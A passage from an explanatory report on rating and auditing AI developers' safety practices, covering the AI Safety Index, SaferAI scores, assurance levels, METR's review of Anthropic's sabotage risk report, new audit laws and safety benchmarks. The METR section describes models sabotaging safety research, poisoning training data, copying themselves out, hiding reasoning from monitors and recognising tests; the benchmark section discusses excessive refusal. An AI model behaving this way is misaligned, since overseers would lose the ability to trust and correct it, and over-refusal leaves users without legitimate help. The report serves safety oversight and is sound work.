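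For these reasons the domain grades are probably more useful than the overall grade. Someone who wants to know whether a company tests its models can look at the risk assessment grade and ignore the company's views on legislation.

### Why outsiders can't check agreement

Because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers can't tell from a published score how closely the reviewers agreed. A domain score of 2.0 could come from seven reviewers who all gave a C, or from three who gave an A, one who gave a C and three who gave an F. In the second case, a different choice of reviewers could easily have produced a very different grade.

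Outsiders also can't see how many people graded each domain, or who they were. This makes comparisons between domains less reliable. If the strictest reviewers graded existential safety and more lenient ones graded information sharing, some of the gap between the two domains' grades would come from the reviewers. Comparisons between companies within a domain are more reliable, provided the same reviewers graded all nine companies.

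The reviewers evidently disagreed about how to grade missing evidence, a basic question for any rating of secretive companies. In their written comments on governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. All three companies still got an F.

Confidentiality probably helps reviewers be frank, especially academics who may want access to a company's models later. The Institute could still publish the number of graders and the spread of grades for each domain without naming the graders. With only two or three graders in a domain, though, a company might guess who had graded it harshly.

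### The limits the Institute admits

The Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For example, the grading sheets record that Anthropic has put most of its safety framework into operation, based on Anthropic's own survey answer. It is also hard to tell how much safety work a company does when it discloses little.

The Index leaves out some important practices. It doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. Safety culture may also count for less than it should, since it is hard to observe from outside.

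The Institute thinks the domain for current harms probably understates harm, because effects such as AI-associated psychosis or damage to education are hard to measure or to attribute to one company. It wants readers to treat benchmark performance in this domain as a floor. It also acknowledges that the panellists' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights is in tension with grading consistently.

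### The Institute as rater and advocate

The Future of Life Institute has its own position on how companies should behave, and it campaigns on AI policy in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. Its summary of the Index gives "creating reputational pressure" as part of the purpose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the Institute's concerns about advanced AI. In a comment that the Institute published with the results, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

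One objection to the index is that companies may lose marks for disagreeing with the Institute, which runs it. The clearest examples are the indicators on the survey and the superintelligence statement, since the Institute describes the statement as its own. Reviewers also read the Institute's case for each indicator alongside the evidence. For the statement, the Institute argues that endorsing it publicly commits a company to restraint and puts global safety ahead of competition.

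Mistral's entry on extreme risks quotes its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calling warnings about them "distraction tactics". This is somewhat relevant, because a leader who thinks a danger is imaginary probably won't spend much on preventing it. But a company could dismiss the risk of human extinction and still be careful about fraud, privacy or cyberattacks, and a score for safety maturity should reflect that.

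Agreeing with the Institute also doesn't appear to earn a company a good grade. Z.ai's chief executive signed the superintelligence statement and the company answered the survey, but it got a D for information sharing. Alibaba and xAI did neither and got the same grade.

A stronger test is to remove the whole information sharing domain, which is the most open to the charge of rewarding agreement. Exact domain scores aren't public, but if the rounding rule also applies to domains, the letter grades give a narrow range for each. Without this domain, most companies would score lower and the rest would stay about the same. Anthropic would fall to about 2.5, OpenAI to slightly under 2.2 and Google DeepMind to between 1.8 and 1.9. The order would be the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba could swap places.

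This doesn't settle the matter, because the reviewers' views could affect the other domains. The clearest case is existential safety, where a reviewer who thinks humans are unlikely to lose control of AI would presumably ask for less from a company's plan. Without that domain, Anthropic would score about 2.9, a B-. The Institute selected reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but a shared outlook isn't a conflict of interest in the usual sense. The grading sheets are public, so someone could give them to a panel with different views and compare the results. That panel might well give higher grades, but it would be unlikely to rank Mistral above Anthropic.

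### How companies have replied

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-source work. The company said customers can build the controls they need into its models, and argued that open models let outsiders scrutinise what a handful of companies would otherwise decide in private.

Mistral has a point about at least one indicator, which covers whether a company stops customers from disabling a model's safeguards through further training. This is much harder once anyone can download the model. However, Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, as NDTV notes, and both got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. Releasing open models also doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

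Three other companies had answered the previous edition in more general terms, without challenging a particular grade or piece of evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported that the edition found companies' practices "far short of emerging global standards". OpenAI told the press that it shares its frameworks and evaluations and tests its models "rigorously", according to The American Bazaar. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated message. Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable.

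Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence that they care, he said that more than half now take part, after little interest at first. He is not a neutral judge, and a company may answer simply to avoid looking secretive. To show that the survey has changed anything, someone would need to identify a practice that a company adopted because of it.

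## What can assessors with inside access establish?

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose. An assessor with inside access can check some of those disclosures by reading internal documents, questioning staff and comparing decisions with policies. But the assessor usually works under a confidentiality agreement and covers one company at a time, often only one or two of its models. The findings go deeper than a rating but rarely include a score.

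### What inside evidence adds

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to finish testing a model for cyberattack capabilities before releasing it. SaferAI can give credit for the promise, and the Institute can look for the test results in the model card, but neither can tell whether the tests finished in time. An assessor can find out from the test logs, the release checklist and the minutes of the launch approval meeting, which can also show whether anyone objected. Interviews help too, because someone may have filled in the checklist after the release, and an engineer may be willing to say so.

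Assessors can also rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which might reveal that it published only the favorable results. Records of the company's computing use may point to a model it did not disclose.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed assessment practice up to December 2025 and found that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, access to a model's internal workings or even basic documents about its training. The deepest access they knew of in private pilots included some internal documents, versions of a model without its usual refusals, written assurances from the company and one staff interview. They knew of no outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture.

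Evaluators also seldom have more than a few weeks to test a model, and sometimes have only days. During that time, the company may update the model, which invalidates earlier results, or switch to a weaker version without notice when its servers are overloaded. Companies often decline to rule out training on an evaluator's questions, and a model trained on them could do misleadingly well on the next test.

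### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels AI Assurance Levels and give rough costs for each, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
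| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial view of model internals; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across several teams | Negligence; departures from policy in the areas examined; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; material false statements | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
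| 4: very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

Levels 1 and 2 differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor might repeat the company's own tests, get the same results and confirm that managers followed the release procedure.

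An audit at a high level can still reach a damning conclusion, as with the hypothetical developer Larkfield. A company could truthfully advertise that it had undergone a level 2 audit even if the auditor found that managers had skipped safety reviews, so a buyer needs to ask for the conclusion as well as the level.

Auditors' published conclusions will probably lean towards good news. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with companies, which may fix problems before the results come out. Fixing them early is good for safety, but it makes the report a poor record of how the company was operating when the auditor arrived.

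Level 1 is achievable now. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 might be ready by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for leading AI systems in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### How a correct finding can mislead

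An auditor can be right about one system and still leave readers with the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. Suppose an auditor spends six weeks on a company's public chatbot and correctly finds that it almost never helps with cyberattacks.

A company whose chatbot has been audited may have other systems that the auditor never examined. Its engineers might use a more capable internal model that has permission to change code and run programs. A government customer might have a version with fewer restrictions. The chatbot is a natural choice for an audit because it is the system most outsiders see, but it may also be the company's safest product.

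The chatbot can also change after the audit. Engineers might give it web access, relax a filter that was blocking too many innocent requests, or send some of its traffic to a cheaper model. These changes can make the product easier to misuse even if the main model stays the same. Even at the time of the audit, the company may have supplied a test version that differed from the one customers use.

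Safe parts can combine into something unsafe. A chatbot might refuse to plan a complete attack but answer a dozen harmless-looking questions from separate accounts run by one person, who then combines the answers. A model that behaves well in conversation may also cause harm as part of an agent that uses many tools over several hours. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, since strong controls outside the model can make one with worrying tendencies fairly safe to use.

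Finally, the company may protect its product well but its internal systems badly. The chatbot might have strict limits on use and staff who watch for abuse, while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied them could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken intellectual property related to AI research from at least two leading developers.

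These errors are a good reason to assess the whole company, but doing so costs far more and requires much wider access. An auditor with a small budget can at least list what the audit did not cover. A maturity rating covers more of the company, but it usually rests on much less evidence about each part.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that the company's models would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and describes the work as practice for possible future obligations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

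METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) deals with two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and nine routes to disaster. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, poison the training data of a later model or copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic's case rested on three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
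- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

The official review took about ten weeks. METR received the full text of the report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the next threshold for autonomous capabilities. Anthropic also let the reviewers talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

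METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant capability. METR asked Anthropic to make the list and the company's responses available to employees. It also arranged to interview staff who hadn't seen the responses, to check for misrepresentation. By publication it had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's responses.

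The most useful result concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

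A rater working from public documents would have had little chance of discovering this, since the original answer was confidential. But METR also relied on Anthropic, which looked again because of METR's question and reported what it found. A company that wanted to deceive the reviewers could probably have repeated its first answer.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It assessed 16 statements from the report, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Three significant issues remained:

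- Opus 4 might not need to write down its reasoning to pursue a bad goal, particularly if training had taught it to keep quiet.
- It might recognise a test without saying so, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less informative.
- Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, mainly undermining safety research and poisoning training data.

METR didn't think any of these issues overturned the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. That reason will weaken as models improve, so reviewers of a more capable model would need better evidence about its goals.

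An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, compared with 3 and 9 in the published version. Between the two versions, Anthropic addressed some of the problems and METR added new ones to the list. The final count therefore applies to a report that METR had already helped to improve.

METR also compared the public report with the full one. It found that the redactions were small, clearly marked and reasonable, and that only a few affected its conclusions. Those few covered the increase in computing power used to train Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's check is valuable because ordinary readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. However, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of the increase in computing power.

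The review gives Anthropic no overall grade. It doesn't cover whether Opus 4 could help a novice make a biological weapon, how well the company protects its models from theft, or whether its board is effective. METR marked the reasoning and the evidence behind each statement separately, and 25 of the 31 marks (81%) were "Sufficient". A score calculated from these marks would show only how well one argument about two models held up, not whether Anthropic manages its risks better than OpenAI.

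Brundage and colleagues class the review as a level 1 audit, which seems fair. It lasted a few weeks longer than a short engagement at that level, used internal documents and relied heavily on the company's own statements. METR has since done similar work on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

### Certificates and maturity models

Some companies instead seek a certificate for their management system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work on AI. The organisation must have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification body then checks whether the organisation meets these requirements.

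The certificate applies to the management system within a stated scope, which might cover only part of the business. It doesn't certify that a particular model is safe. The standard also lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified companies could accept very different risks. The result is a certificate and not a score, so it can't be used to rank them.

In the same year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance arranged under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework has no maturity levels, so anyone who builds a maturity model on it must add a scale and decide what evidence each level requires. Two consultants using the framework could therefore score the same company differently if one gives level 3 for a written process and the other also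 requires proof that staff follow it.

Computer security has more established checks. Brundage and colleagues note that some leading AI developers already use conventional security auditors. But protection against attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting a model through its training data, receives much less outside scrutiny. A favorable conventional security audit could easily give a buyer too much confidence about these newer risks.

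### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Anthropic asked METR for its review, supplied the evidence and had the right to read the text before publication. METR understood this right as a way to prevent leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. Still, a less cooperative company could use the same right to delay a report or argue over its wording.

METR has since secured better terms for some of its work. Its agreements for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave the participating companies no right to approve the industry-level publication. METR calls this a meaningful improvement but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

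According to Brundage and colleagues, AI assessors are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and fees from developers. An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to soften bad news, even if the fee for the current job doesn't depend on the result. An assessor funded entirely by donations would still need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model.

Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing a lot of business if it upset Enron, and it sometimes checked work it had helped design.

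Brundage and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. Auditors could disclose their financial ties, avoid selling consulting to the companies they audit, and wait a set period before moving between audit firms and AI companies. A lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company being audited. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for an auditor who asks for less access.

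Limits on the share of income an assessor gets from one client would be harder to adopt. In other fields, the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. If every client paid the same amount, a firm would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. There are few leading AI developers, so a specialist firm could struggle to find that many clients without taking on other work.

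A more ambitious option is for someone else to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk they cover, but they would have to be willing to insure AI developers. There is little evidence on which arrangement works best, and Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend one.

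Changing who pays may not be enough if the developer still chooses the auditor. A developer that pays into a common fund could still pick the most lenient auditor, so auditors would compete to be lenient. A regulator or insurer could prevent this by both choosing and paying the auditor. The developer would also have to give up its veto over the conclusions, but would keep the right to correct factual errors and protect real secrets.

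### New laws in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. It applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have, together with their affiliates, annual revenue above $500 million.

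The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes under the act. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the rules, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor must sign the report.

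The act only partly protects the auditor's independence. The developer still chooses the auditor and may pay it, but can't make payment depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but the auditor still has reason to hope to be hired again next year, and the audit provisions don't limit how much of the auditor's income can come from one developer.

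The developer also controls the redactions. It must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but can remove trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety. It has to describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow. The copy it sends to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency is redacted too. METR's review included an opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable, but the law doesn't require the auditor to give one.

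Employees have another way to raise concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report. These reports could reveal problems that an auditor misses, especially if managers have withheld documents.

Davis Wright Tremaine noted that, as of July 2026, neither California nor New York required independent audits. In September 2026, California's governor signed two related bills. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry concerns the auditors' own standards, so an auditor's membership is not evidence that the developers it audits are safe.

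An earlier version of AB 1405 suggests how the registry might work. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes enrolment through the state's Government Operations Agency and minimum standards for audits under state law. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a summary of the bill before it became law, also lists bans on conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, and a role for the agency in handling reports of misconduct. If the final rules are similar, developers and the public could at least report leaks and compromised auditors to the agency.

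None of these measures appears to create a score that can be compared across developers. Illinois comes closest, because every large developer will have to publish an audit report with the same basic contents. But the act requires each company to follow a safety framework that it writes itself. Suppose one company promises four outside tests a year and completes three, while another promises to use outside testers "where appropriate" and completes one. The auditor might report a material departure at the first company and full compliance at the second, although the first completed three times as many tests.

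The act does require every framework to cover the same ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, computer security and risks from models used inside the company. A rater could therefore compare the audit reports and score the practices they describe, much as SaferAI scores promises. How well this works will depend on how much the companies redact and whether their auditors investigate to a similar depth, since the act doesn't set an assurance level.

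## What are developers being compared with?

An "industry benchmark" for AI safety can mean at least six different things. Each compares developers with a different reference point, such that a company can do well against one and badly against another on the same evidence.

| Reference point | What a good score means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The median peer | The company does more than a typical rival | The typical rival may do very little |
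| The best peer practice | The company matches the strongest practices found at any rival | Every company may lack the same safeguard |
| Standards from aviation, nuclear power and finance | The company plans for danger as long-established industries are expected to | Some of the methods may not exist for AI |
| Legal duties | The company does what the law requires | The law may require only disclosure |
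| The company's own promises | The company keeps its word | It may have promised little |
| Measured model behaviour | One model did well on set tests | The tests may miss the worst risks, and the next model may behave differently |

### One score, three headlines

SaferAI's rating of Anthropic allows three of these comparisons. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's 2025 framework 34%. The median company got 18%, and the peer ceiling (the score for matching the best rated company on every criterion) was 54%. Anthropic therefore had

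- 34 / 100 = 34% of the full standard
- 34 / 54 = 63% of the peer ceiling
- 34 / 18 = 1.9 times the median.

Anthropic, the top-rated AI developer, meets a third of the standard for managing catastrophic risks. It is nearly two-thirds of the way to the best practice in its industry, and it scores almost twice as high as a typical rival. The same rating can therefore look like a failure against the standard or a success against a typical rival.

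The right comparison depends on what the reader has to decide. A customer choosing between existing suppliers may care most about the median. A company planning its next policy can use the peer ceiling to see what its rivals have already promised. A legislator judging whether the whole industry does enough needs the full standard, because the other two comparisons can't show this.

The median also depends on which companies are in the group. SaferAI gave no score to the six companies that promised a framework but never published one. Counting them as zeros would lower the median to about 13.5%, and Anthropic would then score 2.5 times the median with no change to its policy. Anthropic's other two results would stay the same.

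None of these ratios measures safety directly. A framework that scores twice as high doesn't necessarily prevent twice as much harm.

### When rivals set the standard

If every company weakened its framework enough to halve its score, Anthropic would score 17%, the peer ceiling would be 27% and the median would be 9%. Anthropic would still be at 63% of the ceiling and 1.9 times the median, so only the comparison with the full standard would show its fall from 34% to 17%.

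This could happen in practice, because several companies have written comparisons with rivals into their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, allows the company to justify a release partly by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same, Meta's model might never reach the threshold, however dangerous it was.

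These clauses have some logic. When a dangerous capability is already widely available, one more model that has it may add little risk, and a company that holds back may lose customers without making anyone much safer. But this argument applies only to a single release. If five companies each reason this way, each can truthfully claim to have added little risk while the total keeps growing. A rater who gives credit for being no worse than the competition would miss this increase in total risk.

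Promises to slow down can have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if several well-resourced companies in different countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Such a conditional promise could help end a race that no company can end alone. But neither company said what would trigger a pause or who would decide, so a rater would have little basis for judging whether they had kept the promise.

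### Carrying risk limits over from older industries

A fixed standard avoids the problem of collective weakening, but someone has to choose its criteria. SaferAI took its criteria from Campos and colleagues' *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which argues that AI developers have adopted few of the methods that other dangerous industries have refined over decades. The framework combines those methods with existing practice at AI companies.

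The most important thing they carry over is a link between the risk a company accepts and the safeguards it must have. As Stelling and colleagues summarise it, the procedure works roughly like this:

1. The company sets a risk tolerance.
2. It models, step by step, how its AI could cause that much harm.
3. It chooses a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of danger such as the model's score on a hacking test, and sets a threshold for it.
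4. It chooses a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, and sets a threshold for that too.
5. Once the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the control threshold. If they can't, the company pauses development or deployment until they do.

A hypothetical company might accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model helps a criminal cause more than $500 million of damage. Its analysts estimate that once the model can complete 60% of an expert hacking test, 20 capable criminals a year will try to use it for such an attack. Each one who gets past the safeguards will have a 5% chance of succeeding. If the safeguards let through a fraction *p* of these criminals, the yearly risk is about

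20 × 0.05 × *p* = *p*.

The safeguards can therefore let through at most 1% of them. To leave a safety margin, the company sets the limit at 0.5%. Its paired thresholds are now 60% on the hacking test and 0.5% for criminals who get through.

The advantage is that an outsider can see what to dispute. A critic might argue that a criminal's chance of success is really 20%. In that case, the 0.5% limit would allow a yearly risk of

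20 × 0.20 × 0.005 = 2%,

which is twice what the company said it would accept. Without a stated tolerance, the company still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but nobody outside can tell what that level is.

### Is the comparison with older industries fair?

One reason to think so is that the possible harms are at least as serious. Several companies' own frameworks describe disasters that would kill large numbers of people, so it seems reasonable to expect the same kind of assurance from them as from a nuclear operator. Another reason is that developers could meet many of SaferAI's governance criteria, such as internal audit, without any new science.

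*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. It finds that the companies often leave out basics such as defining risk, explaining how they chose their thresholds, and showing how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards cover these points in vocabulary that fields such as medical devices and aviation have used for years. SaferAI staff co-wrote the memo, so it isn't fully independent support for SaferAI's approach.

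The case against this comparison is that older industries could build their methods on experience that AI developers don't have. Aviation engineers learned from accidents and can test a part until it breaks. An AI developer would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, caused by a model whose abilities may improve unpredictably and which might hide a dangerous ability during testing. In the hypothetical company's calculation, the result depends on the two figures that would be hardest to establish, 20 criminals and 5%.

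*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) supports this objection to some extent. For each step of conventional risk management, it describes the difficulties that advanced AI introduces and the problems that remain open. If researchers are still working on a method, a company's low score for not using it partly reflects the state of the field.

The older standards also have gaps. Ziosi and colleagues note that these standards are often abstract, and that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards only every five years. The general risk management standards they examined rarely mention having outsiders stress-test a product, and don't explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents, which some AI companies' frameworks do.

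The comparison therefore seems fair for governance but rather harsh for risk analysis. A company may have a good reason for not knowing the yearly probability of a catastrophe, but it could still state its best estimate and how uncertain that estimate is.

Stelling and colleagues call their criteria "an aspirational benchmark" and scored only AI companies against them. An airline might also score below 100%, so we also can't conclude from Anthropic's 34% that it is a third as careful as an airline.

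### Legal duties as a yardstick

Laws offer another fixed standard, one that companies can't ignore. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and these developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish information about their risk assessments. Many of these provisions cover the same subjects as the ratings.

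| Subject | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | What the ratings score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Signatories supply one that meets set criteria to the EU AI Office | SB 53 requires a public one that also covers internal use of models | All of SaferAI's criteria; one of the Index's six domains |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing | Both require summaries of risk assessments and results by the time a new model is deployed | How thorough and frequent the tests are |
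| Outside evaluators | Companies may not store or analyse evaluators' test data without permission | Both require companies to disclose how far outsiders were involved | How much access and independence outsiders have, and whether they can repeat the tests |
| Flaws found after release | Rewards for finding flaws are one suggested method | The Index cites no matching provision | Whether the company runs a reward scheme, and what it covers |

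A company can comply with a disclosure rule and still get a poor rating. If it used no outside evaluators, it could presumably satisfy SB 53's disclosure requirement about them by saying so, but a rater would give it little or no credit for outside testing. Conversely, a company with excellent tests could break the law by publishing its summary late.

The Future of Life Institute includes the relevant provisions in the grading sheets for its AI Safety Index, along with Illinois's SB 315. It tells reviewers to use them as context for their own judgement and not as a rubric, so a B doesn't mean a company has met its legal duties. But the law may still influence the grades. The Institute describes an A for risk assessment as requiring "state-of-the-art evaluations" with strong validity and reproducibility, all terms that the EU Code also uses. The Index also goes beyond the law in places, most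 clearly in its domain on existential safety, which the Institute says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address.

SaferAI's scores don't determine legal compliance either. Stelling and colleagues point out that their criteria resemble some provisions of the EU Code, but they leave a full mapping to future work. Until someone does that, we can't rule out that a company scoring 34% complies fully with the Code while a higher-scoring one doesn't.

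### A company's own promises

Checking a company against its own promises is attractive because the company can hardly call the standard unfair. But the company also sets the standard and can change it.

A revision to Google DeepMind's framework made one of its promises harder to check. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the pace of 2020–2024 as an example. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 removed the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". An auditor could have tested a claim about the old threshold against research output in those years. Under the new wording, the company and the auditor could choose different periods and reach different conclusions, both consistent with the text.

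The change may have been justified, since progress in AI research is hard to express as one number. But readers would now learn less from a finding that the company had kept its promise.

### How models behave in tests

Tests of models avoid some of these problems because they measure what a product does. The Future of Life Institute uses three benchmarks developed by academic researchers:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. They include attempts to get around a model's safeguards and a check on whether it balances caution with helpfulness.
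- AIR-Bench, also run by Stanford, contains 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. The score is the share of prompts that the model appropriately refuses.
- TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets to test truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics.

The Institute adds a fourth set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, on which lower scores are better. The Future of Life Institute published these results from May 2026, alongside its own grades:

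| Company and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety | Overall Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | D- |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | D- |
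| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

Meta has no scores because results for its model weren't available. Alibaba did best on HELM Safety and Z.ai on AIR-Bench, yet both got a D- overall, partly because neither has published a safety framework.

A model can also score high on AIR-Bench by refusing too much. All the prompts call for a refusal, so a model that refused everything would get full marks despite being useless. Excessive refusal may partly explain Z.ai's result. Its model scored only 0.46 on the part of HELM Safety that checks the balance between caution and helpfulness, by far the lowest of the eight.

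Averages can hide missing results too. Google DeepMind and xAI have the same HELM Safety score, 0.87, but Google's model got 0.00 on the discrimination test, and its average is only possible if that zero is left out. Including it would give 0.70, close to Mistral's score. The test is multiple choice, so a score of exactly zero more likely reflects a problem with the answer format than extreme prejudice. Leaving it out may well be right, but then the two companies' averages cover different tests.

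A more general problem is that some safety benchmarks partly measure how capable a model is. Ren and colleagues reported this in 2024 and warned of "safetywashing", where a company presents a gain in capability as progress on safety. For example, a model that knows more will probably make fewer factual errors and so look more truthful, even if its developer has done nothing new about safety. Their finding predates every model in the table, so it doesn't show which of these benchmarks have the problem now.

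According to the Future of Life Institute, the six tests in the Center for AI Safety's collection measure traits that don't automatically improve as models get larger, such as honesty under pressure and resistance to misuse. Alibaba's model ranks first of the eight on HELM Safety but fifth on these tests, even though its average leaves out one test for which it had no result. On a set of hazardous virology questions that experts thought a model should refuse, it scored 99.5, which appears to mean that it refused almost none of them. Anthropic's model scored 42.3.

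Another approach is to measure how hard it is to defeat a model's safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the US research non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend on each. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI cautions that even the best result doesn't certify a model as secure, since its testers tried only some of the possible attacks.

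## Do different ratings agree about the same developers?

Three raters published or updated their scores within a week of one another in July 2025. The scorecard on AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website, is dated 13 July. SaferAI released its ratings on 17 July, according to Semafor, and an earlier edition of the AI Safety Index came out the same day. All three rank Anthropic first among the five developers they all cover, but no other position is the same in all three.

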